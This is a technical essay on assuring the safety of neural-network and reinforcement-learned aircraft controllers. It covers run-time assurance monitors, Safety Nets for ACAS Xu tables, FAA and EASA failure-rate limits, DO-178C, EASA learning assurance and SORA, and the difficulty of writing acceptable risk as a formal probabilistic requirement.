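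The monitor has to look ahead by at least the time the backup needs, plus two monitoring intervals to allow for its own computation. It found faults in this certificate on 5 of 323 simulated runs when looking 4 seconds ahead, and on 164 when looking 20 seconds ahead. A fault in the certificate doesn't mean that the satellite would have entered an unsafe state, so looking further ahead can also cause more unnecessary interventions. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the backup may not react in time if the vehicle is already close to the boundary of the safe set.

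### Safety Nets

A Safety Net, the combination of a network and stored corrections described in the first section, uses the network's advisory except in states where the network is known to disagree with the table, where it uses the table's advisory. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) reported these results in August 2026 for the simplified HCAS and VCAS tables.

| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
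|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in all | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both systems fit within the 512 megabytes of the flight computer mentioned earlier. With a worse network, the system would store more corrections, so its advice at the grid points would be just as accurate. The full ACAS Xu has a much larger state space and would need far more memory.

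When the state falls between grid points, the system rounds it to the nearest one and uses that point's advisory, whereas the original table-based systems interpolate the scores. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's bearing. If evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the apparent position of an intruder 10,000 feet away by up to 785 feet. The advisory can therefore differ from the original system's even though the comparison found no errors.

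An earlier Safety Net, which Damour and colleagues published in 2021, covered the states between grid points. They divided the states into 304,000 boxes and used neural network verifiers to check that the network's advice agreed with the table throughout each box. They added any box that failed to the stored corrections. This proves agreement over continuous regions, but they ran the check only for aircraft at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second that had already lost vertical separation. The DLR version covers all the time values in the HCAS and VCAS tables, but only at grid points, and HCAS also fixes the speeds.

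Neither version proves that the table's advice is safe. A Safety Net built from the development version of ACAS X that Jeannin and colleagues checked would repeat that version's faulty "do not climb" advice. If the network gave a better advisory, the comparison would record it as an error and the system would replace it with the table's advisory.

### Shared sensors and blocked escapes

A monitor that receives the same wrong measurements as the controller can approve a command that causes a crash. In the MonoRace crashes that followed a corrupted state estimate, a monitor using the same estimate would have started its predictions from the wrong state.

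Bad measurements can also make the safety system dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues write that a failed navigation unit could lead Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the equipment it depends on and doesn't activate if it detects a failure. LeClair and colleagues describe a similar risk in systems that prevent stalls. If ice blocks the tube that measures airspeed, such a system may push the nose down when the aircraft isn't close to stalling.

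One proposal is to keep Auto GCAS functionally independent of the autopilot that carries out its commands. The autopilot would limit every manoeuvre to its normal rates, so a single fault in Auto GCAS could not cause an extreme manoeuvre. This separation doesn't help if both systems rely on the same faulty sensor. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), which examines the hazards of a neural network controller with run-time assurance, includes a category for scenarios with a common cause.

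Even with perfect sensors, there may be no safe backup. Every landing puts an aircraft in states that a ground-collision monitor would normally forbid. At a descent rate of 10 feet per second, the backup in the example needs about 6 feet to level off, so it would interrupt every landing just before touchdown. Designers therefore switch such systems off for landings, which leaves the aircraft unprotected close to the ground. Braking isn't always a safe backup for a taxiing aircraft either, because the aircraft may stop on a runway where another is about to land.

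Circling needs a lot of space. An aeroplane flying at 200 feet per second and banked at 30 degrees turns in a circle about 4,300 feet across, which may not fit in a valley. A wider choice of manoeuvres helps, because a monitor can wait to intervene until only one still works. Auto ACAS, a related system for avoiding other aircraft, considers nine. In crowded airspace, however, other aircraft may block all of them.

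Another aircraft can also fly into the backup's escape path after the monitor has accepted a command. To rule this out, S must allow for every manoeuvre the other aircraft might make. In the head-on encounter from the earlier sections, if the intruder can climb and descend as fast as our aircraft, there is no state from which the backup is certain to work.

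## How aviation sets acceptable failure rates and assures learned software

Proofs and monitors can make a crash less likely, but they can't rule it out, because sensors fail and every model omits something. Aviation regulators accept some risk. For large aircraft, they limit how often a failure may happen according to how bad the result would be.

The current US guidance is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024). Its basic unit is the failure condition, which is an effect on the aircraft or its occupants, such as the loss of all flight displays, regardless of which faults cause it. The FAA sorts these conditions by severity and limits each one's average probability per flight hour.

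| Severity | Typical effect | Term for the allowed probability | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
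| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

The 2024 revision aligned these categories with the European guidance, AMC 25.1309. The limits are orders of magnitude, so for a catastrophic condition the FAA may accept a calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ as "on the order of" one in a billion.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The British Civil Aviation Authority developed the figure first for Concorde in the 1960s and then for its general airworthiness requirements.

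1. A severe accident happens about once per million flight hours.
2. About 10% of these accidents result from the aircraft's systems.
3. The systems of a new aircraft should do no worse, so all their catastrophic failure conditions together may have a probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per hour.
4. An aircraft has no more than 100 such conditions, and each gets an equal share.

The limit for one condition is therefore

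10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The first two inputs come from history, though the FAA describes the 10% as a rough estimate. Step 3 is a policy decision. The 100 conditions and their equal shares are conventions. The British authority adopted them because adding up every hazard on an aircraft had proved impractical. According to Sassofia (2024), a training company, European guidance calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. If an aircraft had 500 catastrophic conditions, all exactly at the limit, its systems would cause five severe accidents per ten million hours instead of one.

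The FAA adopted the British scheme in 1982 and has kept its values, although airliners now crash much less often than they did in the 1960s. It argues that aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It also insists that the numbers are not accident-rate goals, and that they supplement engineering judgement without replacing it. Experience in service is a good reason to keep the numbers for conventional systems, but a weaker reason to apply them to learned controllers, which airliners have not used.

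### What the limit covers

An "extremely improbable" condition is one that nobody expects to occur in the operational life of all aircraft of a type. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. A condition at the numerical limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours would then occur 0.09 times on average. A hundred such conditions would together cause nine accidents on average, so the description fits each condition better than it fits all of them combined.

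The limit is also an average over the flight, so a controller that works only briefly can meet it on long flights and exceed it on short ones. A learned landing controller that crashed once in 100 million landings would have a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour on ten-hour flights, which meets the limit, and 10⁻⁸ on one-hour flights, which is ten times the limit.

Engineers have to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely the failure, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The FAA counts several failures as one if nobody can show that they are independent. Running copies of a network on three computers protects against a broken computer, but all three copies will give the same bad command for the same input.

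One weakness of run-time assurance is that the backup could break unnoticed long before anyone needs it. The FAA calls such an undetected fault a latent failure. Designers should eliminate latent failures where practical. Where they can't, one accepted approach is to multiply the failure rate by the time a failure can go unnoticed and keep the result below 1/1,000. A backup that breaks once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours.

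Safety analysts don't have to calculate a failure rate for the pilot, and the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors. If the crew can recognise a problem and deal with it without exceptional skill or too much work, analysts may assume that they will. A learned controller that replaces the pilot therefore takes over tasks that never had a numerical requirement, and analysts can no longer assume that a pilot will respond correctly to problems.

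### Small aircraft

The same reasoning gives a much looser limit for light aircraft, because they have more accidents and simpler systems. The FAA's guidance for small aeroplanes, AC 23.1309-1E, uses these figures for the lightest single-engine class.

| | Large aeroplane | Light single-engine aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal accidents per flight hour | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Share due to systems | 10% | 10% |
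| Assumed number of catastrophic conditions | 100 | 10 |
| Limit for each condition | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |

Heavier classes have limits of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸, and small commuter airliners have the same 10⁻⁹ limit as large aeroplanes. The looser limits also keep safety equipment affordable for light aircraft. If a warning system had to meet airliner standards, few owners could buy one, and more aircraft might fly into the ground.

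Regulators consider more than an aircraft's size. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA, the European regulator, plans to apply the 10⁻⁹ limit to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas.

### Drones and the SORA method

A large drone could crash in an empty field without hurting anyone, so the loss of the aircraft is a poor measure of severity. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) therefore starts from the planned operation. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, developed SORA, and European authorities use it to approve medium-risk drone flights.

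1. Estimate the risk to people on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below.
2. Lower the estimate if there are measures that reduce harm, such as a parachute.
3. Estimate the risk of meeting other aircraft from the type of airspace.
4. Combine the two into one of six assurance levels, SAIL I to SAIL VI.
5. Meet a list of objectives for design, maintenance, training and procedures, which become stricter at higher levels.

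The ground-risk part aims for at most one death on the ground per million flight hours. In outline,

deaths per hour = crashes per hour × people per km² × area struck in km² × probability that a person struck dies.

Suppose a crashing drone hits an area of 10 square metres and kills everyone in it. Over a town with 1,000 people per square kilometre, each crash would kill 0.01 people on average, so the target allows one crash per 10,000 flight hours. Over farmland with 10 people per square kilometre, it allows one per 100 hours. A controller that just meets the farmland limit would therefore crash a hundred times too often for use over the town.

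In the United States, the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, in August 2025 for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Under the proposal, manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards accepted by the FAA, instead of obtaining conventional type certification. Drones flying over more densely populated areas would have to meet more requirements. Drones would have to give way to aircraft that broadcast their positions, but would have priority over many that don't. This would change the encounters that a collision avoidance system has to handle, and therefore the model that a proof needs. A final rule can differ from the proposal.

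### Limits for collision avoidance

Standards for collision avoidance use a different measure, the risk ratio. It is the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with the system divided by the probability without it, over the same set of encounters. A ratio of 0.18 means that 18 NMACs happen with the system, including any it causes, for every 100 that would happen without it. The table gives some of the limits.

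| Standard | Situation | Highest risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO standard for crewed aircraft | The intruder has no collision avoidance system | 0.18 |
| | Both aircraft have one and respond to it | 0.04 |
| ASTM F3442, for smaller drones | The intruder broadcasts its position | 0.18 |
| | The intruder doesn't | 0.30 |
| SORA | Airspace with a high risk of encounters | 0.10 |
| | Medium risk | 0.33 |
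| | Low risk | 0.66 |

These limits can't be compared directly with 10⁻⁹, because a risk ratio applies to encounters in which other protections, such as air traffic control, have already failed to keep the aircraft apart. Converting the ratio into a rate per hour requires knowing how often that happens. If an aircraft would have an NMAC once in 100,000 hours without the system, a ratio of 0.18 means it would have one about once in 560,000 hours with it.

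A system can also meet its limit even if it always steers into the intruder in some situations, provided those situations are rare among the chosen encounters. The ACAS Xu networks that Bak and Tran examined had such situations. The standard requires a good average, which simulation can estimate, whereas most of the proofs in the earlier sections are meant to rule out every collision within the model.

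### Why software gets a level instead of a probability

Engineers can measure how often hardware wears out. Software doesn't wear out, so a fault in it is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever an input triggers it. The FAA classes a mistake in the requirements, design or code as an error, which may cause a failure but isn't itself a failure. Engineers therefore don't enter a probability for such mistakes in the safety calculation.

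Developers can find the mistakes in a simple system by testing everything. The FAA accepts that this is impossible or impractical for complex systems and allows development assurance instead, in which developers follow a planned process for finding and correcting errors. The process is more rigorous when an error could do more harm. For software, the usual guide is DO-178C, which has five levels.

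| Level | Worst effect of an error | Number of objectives | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision must change the outcome on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

Typical objectives are that the requirements are consistent, that each piece of code traces back to a requirement, and that tests cover every requirement. At Level A, someone other than the developer has to check 30 of the 71 objectives. Meeting all 71 doesn't show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. The industry accepts Level A for functions whose failure would be catastrophic because it considers the process strict enough.

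DO-333, a supplement from 2011, allows developers to replace some of the reviews and tests with formal proof. The property being proved must have an exact mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and the developers must justify every assumption. They must still run some tests on the aircraft's own computer, since a proof about the code may not cover the hardware it runs on. Airbus has replaced some tests of individual functions in A380 software with proofs.

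The rounding errors and bugs described earlier would make it hard for neural network verifiers to meet the soundness condition. A small, separate proof checker would help. EASA (2026) applies a similar principle to AI-based tools in aviation organisations. If somebody fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need approval. Otherwise it needs approval to a standard that matches the risk. By the same logic, engineers could concentrate on the proof checker and worry less about the much larger verifier.

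### No requirement for a weight

A conventional programmer works from requirements detailed enough to turn into code. The control envelope for climbing, for instance, takes a few lines to program, and a reviewer can match each line to a term in the inequality. None of the 13,000 adjustable numbers in an ACAS Xu network corresponds to "turn right if the intruder approaches from the left", and changing one number can slightly alter the advice in thousands of encounters. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of the existing standards to this shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

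The rules about test coverage are also much less useful for neural networks. The code for a ReLU layer needs only one decision, whether a number is greater than zero, and the program repeats it for every unit. A single run of a network with 300 units will almost certainly take both branches, so testing one encounter would cover that code to the Level A standard.

DO-178C still works for the code that runs a trained network. Developers can write the requirement "compute these layers with these numbers" and trace every line of code to it. This shows that the aircraft runs the network that training produced, but it doesn't show that the network behaves well. If the network imitates a table, developers can also require it to match the table, as in the Safety Net described earlier. A reinforcement-learned controller usually has only its reward to define good behavior, and the reward doesn't rule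 out crashes.

Run-time assurance doesn't fully remove this difficulty. ARP4754, the standard for developing aircraft systems, allows one part of a system to have a lower level if an independent part can contain its errors. When the combined failure would be catastrophic, developers commonly build one part to Level A and the other to at least Level C. With the monitor and backup at Level A, the learned controller would still have to meet Level C, which includes tracing code to detailed requirements.

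### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's approach, which it calls learning assurance, moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data. According to an early EASA paper quoted in Aviation Today (2021), the main challenge is to guarantee that training on sampled data carries over to unseen data. Developers would have to show that their data are correct, complete and representative, and that the trained model performs well enough on new data.

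Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements leading down to the code and verification leading back up. EASA adds a second V, making a W. The first half covers the data, the training and the verification of the trained model. The second half covers putting the model on the aircraft's computer and checking it there. This second check is needed even after a successful proof, because rounding on that computer can change the model's outputs.

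How much evidence EASA wants also depends on the role of the people involved. It distinguishes four levels of AI.

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person understand a situation or decide |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it |
| 3 | Acts with little or no possibility of human intervention in real time |

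A civil version of the Gripen experiments, with a pilot ready to take over, would probably be at Level 2. An autonomous aircraft that nobody was watching would be at Level 3.

EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Its general specifications for trustworthy AI respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers EASA's AI Levels 1 and 2. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, it includes supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later. A reinforcement-learned controller that flies alone is therefore outside its scope because of both its training method and its autonomy. AVweb reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second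 proposal is due to apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

EASA (2026) released a draft third edition of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The paper is non-binding guidance that prepares future rules, and the draft extends it to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3, including operations in which the human user is absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, describes Level 3A, in which a person watches remotely and steps in when alerted, and Level 3B, in which no person is involved.

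Several ideas in the draft bear directly on learned controllers, as the blog post describes them.

- **Scenarios.** Developers have to justify the scenarios that shape a model as well as the data. In reinforcement learning, these would presumably include the simulated flights in which the controller practises. MonoRace's simulator, which predicted crashes poorly, shows how difficult this could be.
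- **Operational design domain.** EASA treats the declared operating conditions as a substitute for tracing behaviour to requirements. Developers can't explain an output by pointing to a rule, but they can show that it occurred under conditions for which they built and tested the system. This is a much weaker link, because the output can still be wrong under those conditions. It also depends on a complete list of them, and TaxiNet's trouble with crossing runways shows how easily something can be missing.
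- **Delegated oversight.** An independent system can take over the role of a watchful human at Level 3. This resembles the monitor in run-time assurance, and would have the same difficulties with shared sensors and blocked escapes.
- **Net safety benefit.** If a system clearly makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step. This would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. Conventional safety analysis gives no such credit for accidents prevented, whereas a risk ratio weighs the collisions a system prevents against those it causes.

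The draft also accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, and aims to bound and manage the uncertainty. This is a little too pessimistic for small networks, since verifiers can already check any stated property for every input in a region.

Developers using reinforcement learning may also need a way to organise the evidence. AMLAS is a method for building a structured argument that a machine-learning component is safe, with evidence for each step from requirements to deployment. Researchers have adapted it to reinforcement learning, where developers repeat the steps. Their worked example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding, so the adapted method still needs to be demonstrated on an aircraft.

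### What formal methods could contribute

EASA and Collins Aerospace studied in 2023 how formal methods could support learning assurance, in a project called ForMuLA. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can help to show three things about a trained model:

- it is stable, so small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output;
- it is robust to disturbances in its input;
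- it complies with its intended behaviour, where engineers can state that behaviour exactly.

The test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use by maintenance staff on the ground. Formal methods and statistical techniques also helped assess the quality of the data.

Some properties of the bearing network are easy to state because engineers know how bearings wear. For example, the estimate should fall as signs of damage increase. The network is also a fairly easy test case because it doesn't steer anything and its output doesn't change its next input. For a flight controller, engineers would also need closed-loop proofs.

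The study found that the tools needed to scale better before developers could use them widely on machine-learning applications. The tools can now solve all of Collins Aerospace's component-life benchmark, but larger image networks and long closed-loop proofs remain hard.

### The industry standard and the FAA

Regulators normally leave the engineering details to industry standards, as the FAA does with DO-178C. A joint group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is responsible for the planned counterpart for machine learning, a single document called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EASA said in 2024 that progress on industry standards, including this group's work, would help to complete its guidance on how applicants can show compliance.

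The group limited the first edition to supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. That scope would cover a network trained to imitate the ACAS Xu table, but not a controller that learned by trial and error in a simulator, even if engineers froze it before the first flight.

EASA is building a general framework first and expects applications to follow it, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. When an applicant proposes something the existing rules don't cover, the applicant and the FAA use a document called an issue paper to settle how that project can show compliance. This allows a simple application to proceed before anyone has solved the general problem, but other developers may not know in advance what the FAA will accept from them.

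The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. It proposes starting with low-risk uses and building on experience. All the proofs in the earlier sections concern learned AI. If a controller kept adjusting its weights in flight, a proof about its earlier weights might no longer apply, and engineers would have to rely on run-time assurance or on a proof that covers every permitted change.

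### Has any learned airborne function been certified?

Developers have come close to certification with systems that warn or advise. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals within 12 months, starting with a system that alerts pilots when they might overrun the runway, followed by traffic detection. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager thought an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, with its safety still being assessed in service.

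EASA's overview of September 2026 names no certified airborne system and describes assistance to aircrew as an application that developers are still exploring. An approved system may still exist, since the overview is about policy and isn't presented as a list of approved products.

The first candidates, runway alerts and traffic detection, leave the pilot to decide what to do. EASA's earlier guidance also includes use cases closer to control, such as an automatic taxiing system it studied with Boeing, but EASA applied the guidance to these cases only in part and as demonstrations. A flight controller trained by reinforcement learning would be much harder for regulators to assess than the first candidates, because it would choose the manoeuvre itself and might have no pilot to correct it.

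## Why an acceptable failure rate is hard to write as a formal requirement

Aviation's numerical limits, such as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, have no definite meaning until somebody decides what to count, in which traffic, and whose risk to measure. Logicians have a notation for writing such a limit into a specification for a verifier to check, but some of those decisions are about values and can't be settled by proof.

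### Writing the limit as a formula

Probabilistic temporal logic adds limits on probability to operators such as "always" and "eventually". The requirement that the probability of an NMAC within time T is at most p becomes

P≤p [ ◊≤T NMAC ],

where ◊≤T means "at some moment within the next T seconds".

In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) proved limits of this kind for networks that imitate a table from VCAS, the simplified system for vertical advice. Each encounter starts 40 seconds before the two aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the formula is "eventually NMAC" (near mid-air collision). The calculation works backwards from the end of the encounter.

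1. Divide the states into cells and list the possible advisories in each, much as Irfan and colleagues did.
2. Give each cell in the NMAC zone a probability of 1.
3. Compute the probability for every other cell from the cells that the aircraft could enter one second later.
4. Where those next cells have very different probabilities, split the cell and compute again.

Step 3 uses the formula

Pr(c) = maxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ · max Pr(c′).

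Here, a is any advisory the network could give in cell c, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations, and c′ is any cell that this combination could lead to. Both maxima assume the worst case, so the result can be too high but never too low. In a trial with the intruder's descent rate fixed, the limit was 100% without step 4, which is useless, and 2.7% with it.

The calculation for the full model took about ten days. It proved that the probability of an NMAC is below 4.73% if both aircraft start in level flight, and below 6.05% from any starting state.

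These percentages are high partly because the model assumes difficult conditions. Every encounter ends with a loss of horizontal separation, so only the vertical gap can prevent an NMAC. Our aircraft responds to each advisory a second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The 6.05% figure is also for the worst starting state, in which our aircraft is descending fast towards an intruder below it that is descending more slowly.

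In another respect, the model may understate the risk. It draws a new acceleration every second, which makes persistent mistakes very unlikely, as in the TaxiNet error model. A pilot who has misunderstood an advisory could easily accelerate the wrong way for several seconds.

A formula like this is true or false in a particular state, so engineers also have to decide in which states it must hold. It can't hold throughout a flight unless NMACs are impossible, because the probability is 1 a second before an unavoidable NMAC. In Katz and colleagues' results for level flight, the highest probability rises from 4.73% at 40 seconds to 100% at zero. A limit on probability therefore has to apply at a chosen starting point, such as take-off or the beginning of an encounter.

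### Choosing the event and the unit of time

The fraction of NMACs that are collisions depends on the size of the aircraft. Suppose two aircraft pass head-on, and treat each as a box 100 feet wide and 20 feet high. Seen from the front, the NMAC zone is 1,000 feet wide and 200 feet high. The boxes touch if their centres are within 100 feet horizontally and 20 feet vertically. That area is 200 by 40 feet, or 4% of the zone, so if every passing position in the zone is equally likely, one NMAC in 25 is a collision. For two drones 3 feet wide and 1 foot high, about one NMAC in 17,000 is a collision.

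The same p for NMACs therefore allows very different numbers of collisions. Limiting collisions directly would fix this, but the proof would then need the shape and attitude of both aircraft. Neither event is exactly the harm that people want to avoid, because a collision between two small drones may hurt nobody, and an NMAC between two airliners could injure passengers if a pilot swerves.

Whether the limit is set per flight hour or per encounter matters just as much. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year and have one encounter every 1,000 hours would log 3 million flight hours and 3,000 encounters a year. A limit of one near mid-air collision (NMAC) per million flight hours would allow the fleet three a year, while a limit of one per million encounters would allow 0.003 a year, or about one in 330 years.

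### The same controller in different traffic

To turn a probability per encounter into a rate per hour, engineers multiply it by the number of encounters per hour, which depends on where the aircraft flies. The table shows an invented example.

| | Quiet airspace | Busy airspace |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per flight hour | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| NMAC probability per encounter without the system | 0.1 | 0.1 |
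| NMAC probability per encounter with the system | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Risk ratio | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Flight hours per NMAC with the system | 10 million | 100,000 |

The controller and its risk ratio are the same in both columns, but the rate of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) differs by a factor of a hundred. If the requirement were at most one NMAC per million hours, the controller would meet it in quiet airspace and fail it in busy airspace. Examining the controller alone therefore cannot show whether it meets the requirement.

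The rate can also change after approval, even if nobody alters the controller. If the number of aircraft in an area doubles, each one meets about twice as many others per hour. Because there are also twice as many aircraft, the area has about four times as many NMACs.

The limits that Katz and colleagues proved are per encounter, so they need the same conversion. If each encounter had a 6.05% chance of an NMAC, keeping NMACs below one per billion flight hours would require an average of about 60 million flight hours between encounters of the kind in their model.

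A risk ratio does not depend on the number of encounters, but it still depends on the mix of encounter types. Suppose one encounter in nine is an overtaking encounter, and the NMAC probability with the system is 0.05 in those encounters and 0.005 in all others. The average is 0.01, as in the table. If half of all encounters were overtaking ones, the average would be 0.0275 and the risk ratio 0.275, above the 0.18 that the ICAO standard allows against an unequipped intruder.

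Published results for ACAS X also vary widely. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), a paper on finding likely failures, ACAS X reduces the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS on large sets of encounters. Differences between the encounter sets probably explain part of that range, and differences between prototypes could too.

### From a proof to a probability

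Most of the proofs in earlier sections contain no probabilities. They show that the aircraft is safe if some assumption A holds, for example that the intruder climbs at no more than 10 feet per second. Such a proof still limits the probability of an unsafe flight. Every unsafe flight either satisfies A or doesn't, so

P(unsafe) = P(unsafe and A holds) + P(unsafe and A fails).

The proof makes the first term zero, and the second can't exceed the probability that A fails. Therefore

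P(unsafe) ≤ P(A fails).

The proof replaces one unknown probability with another that must be estimated separately, though the new one may be easier to estimate. Counting how often aircraft climb faster than 10 feet per second takes much less data than counting how often they nearly collide.

Suppose radar records show that the intruder exceeds 10 feet per second in 2% of encounters. In the busy airspace described above, with one encounter per 1,000 hours, the proof then guarantees at most one NMAC per 50,000 hours, provided the 2% figure is right and every other assumption holds. That guarantee is weak, and engineers could improve it in two ways.

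The proof could cover faster intruders. If only 0.5% of encounters exceed 20 feet per second, the limit becomes one NMAC per 200,000 hours. But in the head-on encounter from the earlier sections, our aircraft would have to start climbing 27.8 seconds before losing horizontal separation, instead of 9.3 seconds. Many of those climbs would be unnecessary, so the stronger guarantee would cause more false alerts.

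They could also estimate how often a broken assumption leads to harm, because many fast-climbing intruders will miss anyway. If one in 20 of those encounters ends in an NMAC in simulation, the rate with the original proof falls to about one per million hours. This figure is probably closer to the truth, but it relies on the simulation, so it is no longer a proved limit.

A real proof has many assumptions, and the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate probabilities:

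P(A fails) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + P(A₂ fails) + … + P(Aₙ fails).

This holds even if the failures are related, as when bad weather affects both the sensors and the pilot. The earlier list of what a model must contain had nine entries. If each entry produced one assumption, and the assumptions equally shared a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, each could fail at most about once in nine billion hours. Intruding aircraft turn unexpectedly far more often than that, so failures of that one assumption would exceed the whole limit.

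Some assumptions don't fail on particular flights at all. The claim that pilots accelerate the wrong way 20% of the time is either roughly right or wrong for the whole fleet, and a probability that it is wrong measures somebody's uncertainty. The guarantee from Peper and colleagues, described earlier, keeps γ, the doubt about the model, separate from β, the limit on the probability of an unsafe run. Anyone who wants a single number can treat γ as a probability and add the two, because

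P(unsafe) ≤ β + γ.

With β = 10⁻⁶ and γ = 0.05, the sum is about 0.05, so almost all of the stated risk comes from doubt about the model. A regulator could reasonably prefer both numbers, but the requirement would then need two limits, and aviation's tables of acceptable failure rates supply only one.

### How the ACAS X costs settled a trade-off

Even a well-defined limit on near mid-air collisions (NMACs) is not a complete requirement for collision avoidance. A system could meet almost any limit by ordering a manoeuvre whenever another aircraft appeared, but pilots would soon ignore it or switch it off. The designers of ACAS X addressed this by giving their Markov decision process a large penalty for an NMAC and smaller ones for alerts, and Katz and colleagues do the same for VCAS.

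Suppose an NMAC costs C and an alert costs c. If p₀ is the probability of an NMAC without an alert and p₁ the probability with one, alerting has the lower expected cost when

p₀ − p₁ > c/C.

With c/C = 1/100, the system alerts only if the alert lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. In 1,000 encounters where an alert would lower that probability from 0.8% to 0.1%, the system never alerts, which avoids 1,000 alerts but allows about seven NMACs that it could have prevented. With c/C = 1/1,000, it alerts every time. In practice the choice is less stark because the system can wait a second and decide again with better information, which the dynamic programming takes into account.

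The ratio c/C is therefore an exchange rate between needless alerts and NMACs, but the designers didn't have to justify that rate. They could choose some costs, compute the table, simulate it on large sets of encounters and change the costs if there were too many NMACs or alerts. *Adaptive Stress Testing* describes both goals, a lower collision risk than TCAS and fewer unnecessary alerts. People can easily accept a system that improves on its predecessor in both respects without deciding how many alerts an NMAC is worth.

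A formal requirement would state the balance explicitly, for instance by asking for the fewest alerts that keep P(NMAC) ≤ p. For a fixed set of encounters, raising the cost assigned to an NMAC generally lowers its probability, so choosing the costs amounts to choosing p. With different encounters, however, the same costs give a different p. Designers who tuned the costs on one country's traffic would therefore not know what level of risk they had chosen for another.

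### Passengers, bystanders and averages

In the example above, alerts and collisions mostly affect the same people, those on board. A limit is harder to agree on when one group benefits and another bears the risk.

Suppose an aircraft with two passengers has to make an emergency landing. In rough terrain, each passenger has a 10% chance of dying and nobody else is in danger. On a road, each passenger's chance is 2%, but there is a 3% chance of killing a driver. The expected number of deaths is 0.20 in the rough terrain and 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 on the road, so a controller that minimises deaths chooses the road. If the driver's death counts w times as much, because the driver never agreed to the risk, the controller chooses the rough terrain when

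0.20 < 0.04 + 0.03w,

which means when w is more than about 5.3. Leaving w out of the specification doesn't avoid the choice, because it amounts to setting w = 1.

An average risk can also be low while a small group faces a high one. In a city of a million people, delivery drones might fly a million hours a year and kill one person a year on average. This meets SORA's target of at most one death on the ground per million flight hours. If the risk is spread evenly, each resident has a one in a million chance of being killed by a drone each year. But if 90% of the risk falls on 500 people who live beside the depot, each of them has about a one in 560 chance.

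A second requirement would prevent this by setting a limit q on each person's yearly risk, so that rᵢ ≤ q for every person i. A limit on the average restricts only the sum of the rᵢ. Checking the new requirement would take a model that includes the routes and where people live. The requirement could also make the service worse for everyone else, since drones that spread their routes to protect the neighbours may have to fly farther and put more people at some risk.

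Many people would rather compare a learned controller with a human pilot than choose a fixed number. The requirement would be

P(accident with the controller) ≤ P(accident with a pilot).

This seems fair, but it needs a pilot to compare with. By the FAA's figures in the previous section, light single-engine aeroplanes have about one serious accident per 10,000 flight hours and large aeroplanes about one per million. A controller with one per 50,000 hours would have a fifth of the light aeroplanes' accident rate but twenty times that of the large ones. Those figures also include mechanical failures, which would still happen without a pilot. Isolating the pilot's share would require a probability of crew error, which the FAA doesn't consider feasible to calculate.

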